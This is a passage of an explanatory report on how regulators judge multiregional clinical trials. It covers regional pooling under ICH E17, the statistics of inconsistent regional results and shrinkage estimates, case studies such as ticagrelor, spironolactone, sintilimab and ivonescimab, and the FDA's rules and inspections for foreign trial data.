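Pooling patients across East Asia is useful only if the countries are alike. A good result for the region doesn't show that the drug works in Korea, which supplied a quarter of the patients. The regulator has to assume that nothing important differs between Korea and its neighbours, so pooling replaces a larger extrapolation with a smaller one, within East Asia.

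Song and colleagues therefore recommend looking for effect modifiers before deciding which patients to pool. If researchers find them, they can pool patients who share the same modifier. For example, if patients in one country tend to weigh less, low-weight patients from every region can help show how the drug works there. This applies the transfer formula, with body weight as z. If researchers can't identify the modifiers, they can pool similar countries instead, but if the countries differ significantly, researchers shouldn't pool at all.

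In practice, effect modifiers are hard to identify, so companies often have to group countries by geography instead. But Song and colleagues mention that the planners of PREVENT, a trial of the antibody secukinumab in a form of spinal arthritis, grouped countries with similar distributions of these modifiers into five pooled regions.

Song and colleagues point out that a pool of regions suitable for studying a drug's benefits may not be suitable for studying its harms. For example, if most patients in an East Asian pool were Japanese, the safety results for carbamazepine would be falsely reassuring for Taiwan, where the gene variant that raises the risk of harm is much more common.

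ICH wants companies to specify the pool in the protocol, because a company that chose it after seeing the results could combine a country where the drug did badly with neighbours where it did well. ICH allows changes during the trial only if the company justifies them, discusses them with regulators first, and protects the trial's integrity.

### Why some regions appear to fail

When researchers divide a successful trial by region, they should expect some disappointing results even if the drug works equally well everywhere. In a trial with 90% power, the true effect is 3.24 standard errors. With five equal regions, each region's standard error is √5 times as large, so the same effect is only 1.45 regional standard errors. The chance that patients in a given region will appear to do better on the placebo is 7.4%. The chance that the drug will appear better in all five regions is 0.926⁵, or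 68%.

| Equal regions | Chance that a given region points the wrong way | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 5 | 7% | 32% |
| 10 | 15% | 81% |

These figures include trials that fail overall. But even among successful trials with five equal regions, more than a quarter would have at least one region where the estimated effect is opposite to the overall result. A review by Salim Yusuf and Janet Wittes, cited by Skerritt and colleagues, examined several claims of geographical variation and concluded that such differences may often be only the variation expected from small national samples.

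A test of treatment-by-region interaction checks whether a treatment's effect differs between regions by more than chance would readily explain. ICH warns that this test often has very low power. Suppose a drug works as planned everywhere except in one region with 22% of the patients, where it has no effect. In a trial with 90% power to detect the overall effect, a comparison of that region with the others would reach significance only 27% of the time.

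A non-significant interaction test is therefore weak evidence that a drug works everywhere. Japan's first criterion would detect the same failure about 74% of the time. But if the drug worked equally well in Japan, the criterion would raise a false alarm 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the interaction test. A regulator can't reduce both error rates without more patients. Which error is worse depends partly on whether patients have another treatment.

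The LEADER trial shows how experts can read the same results differently. It tested whether liraglutide, a diabetes drug, prevented heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in 9,340 patients. *Consistency assessment and regional sample size calculation for MRCTs* (Ren and Xu, 2025) reports each region's hazard ratio, which is the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on the placebo.

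| Region | Share of patients | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 35% | 0.82 |
| North America | 30% | 1.01 |
| Asia | 8% | 0.62 |
| Rest of the world | 27% | 0.83 |
| All regions | 100% | 0.87 |

The drug appeared to have no effect in North America and to prevent more than a third of events in Asia. Ren and Xu see the effect as varying greatly between regions. Skerritt and colleagues cite another analysis, which concluded that the effect was consistent overall.

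The differences between regions could be due to chance. If events were spread across the regions in the same proportions as patients, a rough interaction test gives a P value of about 0.13, which means that differences at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the effect were the same everywhere. But the test could easily miss a real difference, especially in Asia, where few of the patients lived.

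### Estimating the effect in one region

A regulator that wants the best estimate for its own patients can do better than choose between the regional and the overall result. ICH suggests considering a shrinkage estimate, a weighted average of the two, particularly when regional groups are small. Ren and Xu write it as:

shrinkage estimate = *w* × (regional estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (overall estimate)

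*w* = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the regional estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across regions. A small region has a large σ, so its own result gets little weight. If the true effects don't vary, τ is 0 and every region is assigned the overall estimate.

For LEADER, the calculation uses the logarithm of the hazard ratio. If τ is 0.1 on that scale and events were distributed across regions in proportion to patients, Asia's standard error is about 0.20 and its weight about 0.2, so its hazard ratio moves from 0.62 to 0.81. North America's weight is about 0.5, and its hazard ratio moves from 1.01 to 0.94. On these estimates, the drug helps patients in both regions, and the gap between the two hazard ratios is much smaller.

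The regional estimates depend heavily on τ, which is hard to estimate from four regions. If τ were 0.3, they would be 0.69 for Asia and 0.99 for North America. A regulator in North America could reasonably see a modest benefit in the first calculation and almost none in the second. Ren and Xu caution that a common method tends to underestimate τ when the true variation is moderate or large, which would pull the regional estimates too close together.

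Shrinkage also makes a poor test of consistency. Ren and Xu apply Japan's first criterion to the shrinkage estimate instead of the region's own result. In one of their examples, a region with up to 80% of the patients has at least a 96% chance of passing, and the chance rises as its share falls. A region with hardly any patients passes because its estimate is almost entirely the overall result. A regulator can use shrinkage to estimate a region's effect, but it should use the region's own data to check consistency.

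Researchers can also use data from other regions selectively. In *Toward Efficient Estimation of Regional Treatment Effects in Multi-Regional Clinical Trials*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) note that an estimate based only on local patients wastes information, while simple pooling can introduce bias. Their method adjusts for patients' characteristics, checks for remaining regional differences, and uses data from other regions where it finds none. They show that with enough patients the estimate approaches the true regional effect even if their model is wrong. But the method can't fully solve the problem of small regions. *Ethical clinical trial design and differences in treatment effects* notes that small samples within populations often limit how precisely researchers can measure differences between them.

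### Explaining a difference

If regions differ by enough to matter clinically, researchers should look for an explanation. ICH recommends planning this search in advance and proceeding in three steps:

1. Examine the factors that the planners already knew to vary between regions and expected to affect the outcome or the drug's effect.
2. If these don't explain the difference, examine other factors known to predict how patients fare, since such factors often change a drug's effect as well.
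3. If the difference remains, look for other plausible reasons, if necessary with data from other trials.

Disease severity is one of ICH's examples. If a drug helps severe cases more than mild ones, its average benefit will be smaller in a region with milder disease, as the invented drug's was where poor metabolisers were common. That region's regulator can then judge the drug's benefit by disease severity, without having to treat its population as a special case.

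The later steps can easily produce false explanations. If researchers test 20 independent factors that have no real influence, each at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to matter. Researchers found a possible explanation for ticagrelor's poor result in North America only after seeing the result, so it was hard to know how much to trust the explanation.

ICH lists several considerations for judging whether a regional finding is credible. The finding should make biological sense, and the same pattern should appear for other endpoints in the trial or in another trial of the same drug. Regulators should also consider the strength of the evidence, the statistical uncertainty, and whether the difference matters to patients. ICH doesn't assign weights to these considerations, just as it doesn't to the properties listed in E5.

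Timing can also create a false difference between regions. *Basic Considerations for the Consistency Evaluation Based on ICH E17 Guideline* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a drug that has no effect for six months and then reduces the event rate by 30%. If one region starts recruiting six months after the others and researchers analyse all the data on the same day, its patients will have been followed for less time after the drug starts working, so the drug will look weaker there even if it works just as well.

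Long and colleagues recommend describing consistency with several measures rather than relying on one criterion or a formal hypothesis test. This makes sense because a reasonable criterion, such as Japan's first, gives a false alarm one time in five. But several measures give a company more chances to find one that looks good, so the regulator and the company should agree before the trial which measures matter most and what happens if the measures conflict. Most of the organisations listed in the paper's affiliations are drug companies, which benefit from flexible standards.

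### How far practice matches E17

Asano and colleagues, who include staff of the Japanese regulator, compared the 167 trials with 18 principles from E17. Japan had approved all the drugs in the study before it put E17 into effect in June 2018, so the comparison shows where practice already matched the guideline, not whether companies complied with it.

| Principle | Trials with documents showing that they followed it |
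|---|---|
| Same comparison treatment in all regions | 100% |
| Same dose in all populations | 99% |
| Comparison of Japanese and overall results | 99% |
| Standardised handling of efficacy information | 52% |
| Standardised handling of safety information | 50% |
| Allocation of patients to Japan | 41% |
| Training or validation for subjective primary endpoints | 31% of the 97 trials with such endpoints |

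Nearly every company compared the Japanese and overall results, but far fewer documented how they had made the measurements comparable. If doctors in two countries score symptoms differently, even a good statistical comparison can't separate that difference from a difference in the drug's effect.

The true figures are probably higher, because Asano and colleagues used only public documents, and companies usually describe patient allocation in unpublished protocols. The study also left out drugs that Japan didn't approve, whose trials may have been weaker.

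Pooling was almost absent. Of the 138 trials not confined to Asia, Asano and colleagues found only two in which researchers compared Asian patients as a group with the overall population to support the Japanese results. Companies had planned these trials before E17 introduced pooling, but progress since then has been slow. EFPIA (2021), the European drug industry's federation, reported that companies in its 2020 survey had difficulty getting regulators to accept pooling. Many in the industry also didn't know about ICH's training materials or didn't use them.

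In 2026, Skerritt and colleagues still listed slow adoption of pooling among the reasons for E17's limited uptake, along with confusion over what counts as a region. They report that in South Korea, for example, the written rules typically don't require a specific number of local patients, but the regulator often tells companies how many it expects. They propose that ICH publish questions and answers on E17, as it did for E5.

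Under the procedure that Song and colleagues describe for China, researchers analyse the whole trial first, then the pooled population, and then the Chinese patients. The Chinese results still matter, and Song and colleagues warn against having too few Chinese patients in the pool. A company can therefore use pooling to recruit fewer local patients, but it can't expect to do without them.

It is also unclear how much delay the lack of pooling causes. EFPIA argues for wider use of pooling but acknowledges that Japan and South Korea were already approving new medicines at about the same time as other major markets. This may be compatible with the drug lag that Skerritt and colleagues describe, because approval dates leave out drugs that companies never submit.

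## Trials in which regions disagreed

When one region's result differs from the rest, patients there may respond differently, their doctors may treat them differently, some hospitals may have run the trial badly, or the difference may be due to chance. The right response depends on the cause, which regulators often can't determine from the trial alone.

### Ticagrelor and aspirin

PLATO was an international trial that compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel, an older anti-clotting drug, in patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack or severe chest pain. Over the whole trial, patients on ticagrelor had fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than those on clopidogrel, but in North America they had more.

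Chance could explain the American result, since even in a successful trial the new drug can easily look worse than its comparator in a small region. But researchers also found a possible cause in the doses of aspirin. Most patients also took aspirin, and American doctors often prescribed much higher doses than doctors elsewhere. Ticagrelor compared well with clopidogrel in patients on low doses of aspirin and poorly in those on high doses.

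This evidence has two weaknesses. Researchers found the pattern after searching through many factors, and doctors chose each patient's aspirin dose rather than assigning it at random. If the patients who were given more aspirin also differed in some other way, that difference could be the real cause.

A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning each patient both to one of the two drugs and to a high or low dose of aspirin. It would have to be large, because with half the patients on each aspirin dose, detecting a difference in the drug effect between the two halves takes four times as many patients as detecting an overall drug effect of the same size.

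The FDA approved ticagrelor in 2011 without such a trial, but with a prominent warning against taking more than 100 mg of aspirin a day with it. The decision made sense even though the explanation was uncertain. Doctors can change a patient's aspirin dose, unlike the frequency of a gene variant. If aspirin was the cause, the warning would protect patients, and if it wasn't, most would lose little by taking a low dose.

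The warning would not help if the problem was in the trial's data. *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, published an investigation in 2024 that questioned the data from PLATO, and another in 2025 that questioned data from smaller studies of ticagrelor's effect on platelets, the blood cells that start a clot. The US Department of Justice had closed an inquiry into PLATO in 2014 without taking action. Errors in the data could explain the North American result only if they affected some regions more than others.

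### Spironolactone and the conduct of a trial

TOPCAT tested spironolactone in patients who had symptoms of heart failure even though their hearts pumped with nearly normal strength. The drug had no clear benefit overall, but patients in the Americas appeared to benefit, while those in Russia and Georgia did not.

The regional difference could have arisen even if Russian and Georgian patients respond to the drug as other patients do. Researchers have questioned whether many participants in Russia took the tablets. Patients on placebo in Russia and Georgia also had far fewer deaths and hospital admissions than those in the Americas, which suggests that some patients in Russia and Georgia didn't have the disease.

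Suppose a drug lowers the risk of an event from 20% to 16% in people who take it. If 40% of the patients assigned to it never take it, the risk in the whole group is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 20 = 17.6%. The drug then appears to prevent 12% of events instead of 20%, and the trial would need nearly three times as many patients to detect the smaller effect.

Recruiting more patients from the same hospitals would make a wrong result more precise without correcting it. Researchers can instead test stored blood for the drug or its breakdown products to see whether patients took it, and check the records behind each diagnosis. If both checks raise doubts, a regulator has good reason to discount the region's result. But the regulator should apply the same checks in every region, because a company that investigates only the regions where its drug did badly will find more reasons to discount bad results than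 good ones.

### Sintilimab and the limits of a one-country trial

In PLATO and TOPCAT, regulators could compare results from several regions. But when the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly asked the FDA to approve sintilimab for lung cancer, they relied on a trial run only in China. Sintilimab is an antibody that helps immune cells attack tumours by blocking PD-1, a protein that restrains those cells. The FDA declined to approve it in 2022.

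Only one of the agency's several objections was about the patients. They all lived in China, so the trial couldn't show whether the drug worked equally well in the United States. On its own, this was probably the weakest objection. Sintilimab is an antibody, so it was less likely than most drugs to act differently across populations, and related antibodies were already in use in many countries.

The objection to the control treatment was stronger. The control patients received chemotherapy without a PD-1 drug, but American doctors were by then commonly giving the two together. American patients would therefore be choosing between sintilimab and another PD-1 drug, and the trial hadn't compared sintilimab with one. The endpoint was also a problem, because the trial mainly measured how long patients went before their cancer grew, while competing drugs had already lengthened survival. Finally,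 the companies had not consulted the FDA before the trial started, so the agency couldn't raise these problems when they were easy to fix.

Under E5, the data package was incomplete because of its control and endpoint. A small American study with the same design would have addressed only the doubt about whether the results applied to American patients. The FDA recommended a new multiregional trial that compared sintilimab with standard treatment and measured survival.

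### Ivonescimab's path from China to the United States

Ivonescimab, like sintilimab, reverses the usual direction of bridging, since it was first tested in China and the American regulator had doubts. It is an antibody that blocks both PD-1 and VEGF, a signal that helps tumours grow blood vessels. The Chinese company Akeso developed it. In December 2022, the American company Summit Therapeutics agreed to pay $500 million upfront for the rights in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny*, an opinion article by a healthcare banker. China approved the drug in May 2024.

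By then, Akeso had almost finished recruiting for a Chinese trial called HARMONi-A. The patients had *EGFR*-mutated lung cancer that had grown despite treatment with gefitinib or a similar drug. They received chemotherapy with either ivonescimab or a placebo. The companies moved the eligible Chinese patients into a new trial, HARMONi, and added patients from North America and Europe, which Akeso's chief executive later called "a bit of a shortcut".

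HARMONi had 438 patients, 273 from China and 165 from Western countries. Its two primary endpoints were overall survival and progression-free survival, which is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies.

HARMONi counts as a multiregional trial, but it resembles a foreign trial with a bridging study attached, because most of the Chinese patients enrolled before the first Western patient did. Any difference in results between the two groups could therefore come from the patients themselves, their hospitals or when they enrolled.

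### Eighteen events

HARMONi met its first endpoint. Summit Therapeutics' *Longer-Term Follow-Up of Western Patients Showed Improving, Favorable Trend in Overall Survival* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 0.52 for progression or death, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.66. The median time without progression was 6.8 months with ivonescimab and 4.4 months without it.

Summit had earlier described the benefit as consistent in patients from Asia and elsewhere. The regional results are less clear. Fierce Pharma's *Summit's global PD-1xVEGF data challenge regional consistency claims* (2025) reported them as percentage reductions in risk.

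| Analysis | Western hazard ratio | Chinese hazard ratio | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned analysis | 0.30 (18 events) | 0.56 (257 events) | 0.52 |
| Longer follow-up | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

In the planned analysis, ivonescimab appeared to work much better in Western patients than in Chinese patients. But only 18 events occurred among the Western patients, so their true hazard ratio could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The overall result came almost entirely from Chinese patients.

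In a trial that measures the time to an event, the amount of information depends on the number of events, not the number of people enrolled. Western patients made up 38% of HARMONi's participants, well above the 22% that Japan's first criterion would require in a trial with 90% power, but they accounted for less than 7% of the events.

With longer follow-up, the drug appeared to work somewhat better in Chinese patients, reducing risk by 45%, compared with 33% in Western patients, a gap of 12 percentage points. Before seeing these results, the stock analyst Clara Dong had set 10 points as the most they could differ and still be called similar. Another analyst, Daina Graybosch, had told Fierce Pharma that a gap above 10 points would be "really bad".

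The analysts were right to choose a limit in advance, but HARMONi was too small for the limit they chose. Even if the true effect were the same everywhere, the Western result would look at least 10 points worse about a quarter of the time. A rough interaction test on the longer follow-up gives a P value of about 0.4, so the gap is easily compatible with chance. It is also compatible with a real difference larger than 12 points. Researchers would need about 1,600 events in each region to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the size observed. Judging from the confidence intervals, HARMONi had about 330 across both regions combined.

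Summit could have avoided the imbalance in the planned analysis more easily. The width of the Western confidence interval implies that about 95 Western patients had progressed or died by the later analysis. If the protocol had required a minimum number of events in each region before anyone looked at the results, the main analysis would have included much more data on Western patients. It would also have come later, which is a real drawback for a company and for patients waiting for the drug.

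### A survival benefit that grew with time

The survival results in the two regions, by contrast, seem to be moving closer together. The table combines the 2025 figures with those in Summit Therapeutics' *Updated HARMONi Data Presented at WCLC 2026 Demonstrate Consistent Overall Survival Results* (2026).

| End of data collection for Western patients | Western median follow-up | Western hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | Whole trial (95% interval) |
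|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 9.2 months | 0.98 (0.55–1.73) | 0.79 (0.62–1.01) |
| September 2025 | 13.7 months | 0.84 (0.53–1.32) | 0.78 (0.62–0.98) |
| June 2026 | 23.2 months | 0.76 (0.52–1.10) | 0.76 (0.61–0.95) |

The hazard ratio for Asian patients was 0.76 throughout, because their data stopped in April 2025, when their median follow-up was 32.7 months.

The ivonescimab trial narrowly missed statistical significance in its planned survival analysis in April 2025. The P value was 0.057, and the threshold was 0.0448. At that point the drug seemed to have no effect on Western patients' survival, but by June 2026 their hazard ratio matched that of Asian patients.

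Short follow-up of Western patients is a plausible reason for the disagreement. Fierce Pharma noted that the survival curves in HARMONi began to separate only after about nine months, roughly as long as the typical Western patient had been followed by April 2025. Long and colleagues warn of this problem with drugs whose effect is delayed. Summit executives blamed the short follow-up on slow recruitment, which they said happened partly because hospitals had not fully recovered from the pandemic and partly because few Western doctors had heard of the company or the drug.

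The confidence intervals imply about 47 Western deaths by April 2025 and 110 by June 2026. The hazard ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.76 over that time, so it must have been about 0.63 among the deaths between those dates. That fits a delayed benefit, but with so few deaths, a difference this large between the earlier and later periods would occur by chance about one time in four.

In the September 2025 analysis, patients who received only chemotherapy had a median survival of 14.0 months in both regions, which further supports the view that the two groups were alike. If Western patients had been much sicker, or had received much better treatment afterwards, their survival would probably have differed. The match is weaker evidence that the drug works equally well in both regions, since a treatment can work differently in patients who would otherwise live equally long.

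Summit called the final results consistent across regions. The two estimates do agree, but the confidence interval for Western patients runs from a large benefit to a 10% increase in the risk of death. Even if the true hazard ratio was 0.76, a group with 110 deaths had only about a 30% chance of producing a statistically significant result. An 80% chance would require about 417 deaths, more than twice the number of Western patients in the trial.

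The lower P value for the whole trial in 2026, 0.015, is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Summit kept following one group after the planned analysis had failed, giving itself further chances to find a significant result. According to the FDA's letter to Summit, follow-up in China appeared to have ended earlier because trial sites there closed during 2025. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the benefit in Chinese patients would have lasted.

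### Why the FDA refused

Summit applied for approval anyway, and the FDA rejected the application in November 2026. Summit announced the decision on 15 November and attributed it to the lack of a significant survival benefit. The FDA published its letter two days later, and BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection letter reveals FDA’s deeper concerns about trial design, safety* describes further objections. Because 93% of the events occurred in China, the agency couldn't determine whether the benefit in progression-free survival applied to American patients. It had warned of this problem in March 2023, two months before the trial expanded to the West, and again in May 2025.

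The FDA also thought the delay in progression was modest compared with the added harm. In HARMONi, 9.6% of patients on ivonescimab had severe immune-related side effects, versus 6.0% of the other patients. Severe side effects possibly related to blocking VEGF affected 7.3% and 3.2%, respectively.

E5's distinction between completeness and extrapolation helps separate these objections. The demand for a survival benefit concerned completeness, meaning whether the evidence showed that the drug was worth using at all, and the FDA would have made it even if every patient had been American. The concentration of events in China concerned extrapolation, and on that point the later data gave Summit a better case than the planned analysis had.

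The Bayesian method of Hsiao and colleagues can be applied to the 165 Western patients as if they were a bridging study, with no weight on the Chinese data. On the longer follow-up, it gives a probability of about 97% that ivonescimab delays progression in Western patients and about 92% that it lengthens their survival. Both exceed the 80% minimum that Hsiao and colleagues suggest. But bridging requires an acceptable foreign result, and the FDA did not accept the Chinese one. The analyses of the longer follow-up also came after the planned ones, so Summit could see how the trial was going before it presented them.

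Summit points out that no treatment approved in the United States has shown a significant survival benefit for these patients, so in refusing ivonescimab, the FDA held it to a standard that nothing else on the market has met. But the agency had warned in 2025 that a significant survival benefit was "necessary to support marketing authorization" (BioSpace, *Summit’s Potential Keytruda Rival Gets November FDA Decision Date*, 2026), so the company knew the risk when it applied.

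To resolve its objections, the FDA recommended a new multiregional trial in the same disease. Besides an improvement in overall survival, the agency could accept a significant and clinically meaningful improvement in progression-free survival or another measure of benefit to patients. This suggests that both the missed endpoint and the agency's doubts about how HARMONi was put together mattered.

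### A second global trial

Two weeks after the rejection, Summit announced results from HARMONi-3, which recruited patients in Asia, Europe and North America from the start. It compared ivonescimab with pembrolizumab (Keytruda), a widely used PD-1 drug, as the first treatment for advanced lung cancer. All patients also received chemotherapy. BioSpace's *Summit shares rise 70% as ivonescimab beats Keytruda in lung cancer survival* reports results for about 600 patients with squamous cancer, which begins in flat cells lining the airways. The median time without progression was 10.4 months with ivonescimab and 6.4 months with pembrolizumab, and the hazard ratio was 0.70.

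HARMONi-3 avoided the main weakness of HARMONi. Executives quoted in MarketBeat's *Summit Therapeutics Lung Cancer Drug Tops Pembrolizumab in Late-Stage Trial* said that close to 60% of participants and most of the events came from North America and Europe, and that the benefit was consistent between Asian and Western patients.

HARMONi-6, a Chinese trial in the same type of cancer, offers a partial check. ESMO Daily Reporter's *First-line ivonescimab plus chemotherapy improves progression-free survival in squamous NSCLC* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 0.60 among its 532 patients, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.78. The global result of 0.70 lies within that interval, though the control patients in China received a different PD-1 drug, tislelizumab.

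The two results do not rule out a regional difference. If the hazard ratio in HARMONi-3 was 0.60 in Asia and 0.78 in the West, and Western patients had 60% of the events, the overall hazard ratio would also be 0.70. Regional results described as "consistent" could differ by that much, so a regulator needs the hazard ratio and confidence interval for each region.

HARMONi-3 also provides some evidence on side effects. In BioSpace's *Summit, Akeso’s Keytruda Challenger Wins Chinese OK as US Approval Questions Linger*, one expert suspected that Chinese trials of ivonescimab understated its harms, and others mentioned cultural differences in how patients report them. In HARMONi-2, a Chinese trial that compared ivonescimab with pembrolizumab without chemotherapy, serious treatment-related side effects affected 29.9% of patients on ivonescimab and 21.6% of those on pembrolizumab. In HARMONi-3,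 the figures were 30.6% and 23.1%. The similar gaps are mildly reassuring about serious harms, though the two trials used different treatments. They are weaker evidence about milder harms, because reports of those depend more on what patients choose to mention.

Survival data from HARMONi-3 were still immature when Summit made the announcement. The trial can't directly support the rejected application, because its patients have a different form of the disease and haven't had the same earlier treatment. Its results make a large regional difference in ivonescimab's effect less likely, but a regulator that relied on them for patients with *EGFR* mutations would be extrapolating between forms of the disease as well as between countries.

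### Telling the causes apart

These cases belong to different categories, although some could belong to more than one.

| Cause of the difference | Likely example | Evidence that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A characteristic of patients that changes the drug's effect | Gefitinib, through the *EGFR* mutation | Measurements of the characteristic in every region, and a comparison of patients who share it |
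| Local medical practice | Ticagrelor, through aspirin | A trial that assigns the practice at random as well as the drug |
| Conduct of the trial | Spironolactone | Blood tests for the drug, checks of the diagnosis and inspections |
| Chance or short follow-up | Ivonescimab in HARMONi | More events in the region, ideally in a new trial |

Sintilimab isn't in the table because its trial covered only one region, so the FDA had no regional results to compare. A multiregional trial can supply that comparison, but the agency's other main objection was to the control treatment, which adding regions would not resolve.

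Aspirin is a plausible explanation for the regional difference in ticagrelor's results, but chance remains a serious alternative. The FDA could act without choosing between them only because a warning about aspirin placed little burden on patients. If the suspected cause had been a common gene variant, a warning would have deprived many patients of the drug, and the agency would have needed stronger evidence.

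Enrolling more patients can rule out chance, but it can't separate the other causes of a regional difference. Even if HARMONi had included thousands of patients and found a definite difference between China and the West, researchers would not know whether it came from ancestry, later treatments or how hospitals measured tumours. Data from patients of Chinese descent treated in North America could help separate ancestry from medical practice. Comparing hospitals within the same country is the most useful way to detect problems in how the trial was run, because a difference between populations should appear in all of them, while a failure to give patients the drug may be confined to a few.

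When a region's result is surprising, a regulator should usually check first how the trial was conducted. Blood samples and hospital records may already exist, so these checks can take much less time than a new trial. If patients didn't take the drug or didn't have the disease, the regulator doesn't need to look for an explanation in genetics or local medical practice.

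## What regulators require today before they rely on foreign trials

American regulations allow reliance on a foreign trial only if it was conducted properly and its results apply to American patients. East Asian regulators put more emphasis on having local patients in the trial. Either requirement can protect patients and can also bring research to the country that imposes it.

### The conditions in American law

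The FDA can approve a drug entirely on foreign trials if the application meets three conditions. FindLaw's *Foreign data* reproduces the regulation, section 314.106 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations:

1. The data apply to the American population and to American medical practice.
2. Investigators "of recognized competence" carried out the studies.
3. The FDA can consider the data valid without visiting the trial sites or, if it thinks a visit necessary, can validate them by inspection or other appropriate means.

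If an application fails any of these, the FDA can't approve it on the foreign data alone. But under the regulation, the FDA is to apply the policy "in a flexible manner", depending on the drug and the data.

The first condition covers what E5 calls extrapolation. It mentions medical practice as well as population, so a foreign trial could fail it even if the patients closely resembled Americans, for example because their doctors used a different standard treatment. According to the law firm Foley Hoag's *When FDA Oversees Trials Overseas* (2026), the FDA may then require further studies in the United States or a supplementary group of American patients. The other two conditions concern whether the FDA can trust the data, and recruiting more representative patients wouldn't satisfy them.

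A second regulation, section 312.120, covers foreign trials that a company runs without an investigational new drug application (IND), the filing that puts a trial under FDA oversight from the start. According to LegalFix's *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND*, the FDA accepts such a trial as support for approval if it was well designed, followed good clinical practice, and can be inspected if the agency thinks that necessary. Good clinical practice requires, among other things, that an independent ethics committee review the trial and that participants freely consent.

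Before 2008, these trials had to follow the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles by the World Medical Association. The final rule (GovInfo) replaced that requirement with good clinical practice, a standard that covers the integrity of the data as well as ethics (FDA, 2012).

The company must describe the investigators' qualifications, the research facilities, how staff obtained consent, what incentives participants received and how it monitored the trial. The FDA can also ask for case and hospital records. These documents help the FDA judge a trial that its staff did not observe, although the company seeking approval supplies them.

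If a trial doesn't meet the conditions, the FDA won't accept it as support for approval but will still examine the data. This makes sense because a badly run trial can reveal a serious harm even if it can't establish a benefit. A company can ask the FDA to waive any of the conditions, and the agency may agree if that would serve public health.

### American patients in cancer trials

In September 2024, the FDA issued draft guidance, *Considerations for Generating Clinical Evidence from Oncology Multiregional Clinical Development Programs*, explaining in more detail what it expects from international cancer trials. According to AgencyIQ's *External groups seek to chart course for global oncology trials*, the guidance was meant to set expectations after the agency rejected sintilimab. The guidance reports that the American share of participants in such trials has been falling, which makes it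 harder to check whether a drug works as well in American patients as in others.

The three conditions in section 314.106 apply to applications based solely on foreign data. According to the draft, the FDA also expects the results of a multiregional trial to apply to American patients and medical practice. It recommends enrolling enough Americans to assess both, so a company that added only a few to avoid the three conditions would still fall short.

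How many patients should come from each region depends on how common the cancer is in the United States:

- For common cancers, such as breast or colorectal cancer, the FDA recommends equal numbers from each major geographical region in the trial, including North America.
- For cancers that are much less common in the United States than elsewhere, such as squamous cell cancer of the oesophagus, it recommends numbers proportional to each region's size and how common the disease is there.

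The regions are continents or similarly large areas, not countries. If Asia, Europe, North America and South America each contributed a quarter of the patients in a trial with 90% power, and the drug worked equally well everywhere, the North American results would have an 82% chance of meeting Japan's first criterion for consistency. But some of the North American patients might be Canadian or Mexican, and the recommendation on allocation doesn't set a minimum number of Americans.

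Equal allocation also doesn't guarantee equal information, because the FDA defines allocation by participants, not events. A company could recruit the recommended number of patients in North America and still have too few events among them at the first analysis, as happened with HARMONi's Western patients.

The FDA recommends that early studies include people from all the regions where the company plans to run the later trial. If these studies find no difference between populations, that isn't enough to justify running the main trial in a single foreign country, because early studies are too small to reliably detect one. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in 40% of patients in one region and 20% in another. A study with 20 patients from each region would find a statistically significant difference less than 30% of the time.

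A company may still be able to enrol a large share of patients in one foreign region if it runs a second pivotal trial whose patients represent the American population. The FDA wants to discuss such plans before either trial starts. A company with only one pivotal trial should generally spread it across several continents.

Drug companies and research groups objected that the recommendations would be hard to follow. In *Stakeholders seek changes to FDA’s oncology multiregional trial guideline*, Al-Faruque (2024) reports that Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, asked the FDA to define "representative" more precisely and to allow more flexibility for rare cancers. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, which represents companies that run trials for drug makers, said some American hospitals were declining cancer trials because they already had too many. If so, equal allocation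 could delay a drug for a common cancer even if plenty of American patients were willing to take part.

The drug company Regeneron wanted permission to pool patients from similar countries or use shrinkage estimates when a group is small. Both methods use data from patients elsewhere, so an application that relied heavily on them would leave much of the FDA's original doubt unresolved.

The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to the FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*. Even a final version wouldn't bind companies, which could propose another approach that complied with the law. But a company that ignored the draft would take a considerable risk, because the FDA has raised the same concerns about sintilimab and ivonescimab.

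### Inspecting hospitals abroad

On 2 September 2026, the heads of four FDA centres published *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional*, an editorial on foreign trials. It raises three concerns about trials with few or no American patients. The results may be harder to apply to Americans, Americans lose the chance to try new treatments, and the FDA finds foreign sites harder and more expensive to inspect, especially without notice. Most of the editorial is about inspection.

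If the FDA can't confirm that a trial followed good clinical practice, it can refuse to count the data. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026) reports that the agency can also discard data it finds to be false and refuse or withdraw approval if the remaining evidence is too weak. Audits have found invented participants, falsified laboratory results and concealed side effects. Finding out whether such fraud is more common abroad would require comparable inspections in several countries.

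The FDA plans more foreign inspections, including of early trials, and is revising how it chooses sites to reflect the risks in particular countries or regions. Suppose 3 of the 60 hospitals in a trial invented data. Inspectors who visited six hospitals at random would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one of them. If the inspectors correctly suspected a country that had 20 of the hospitals, including all three that invented data, and made all six visits there, the chance would rise to 68%. If they made all six visits in the wrong country, the chance would be zero, so it would be sensible to keep some inspections random.

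The FDA can also get help with trial inspections from other regulators. Foley Hoag describes the agency's growing collaboration with the European Medicines Agency and with regulators in the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. China's regulator isn't on that list, although China accounted for 39% of all trials registered in 2024, according to an FDA figure cited in *The Race For Clinical Trials*, a law firm's article on Mondaq.

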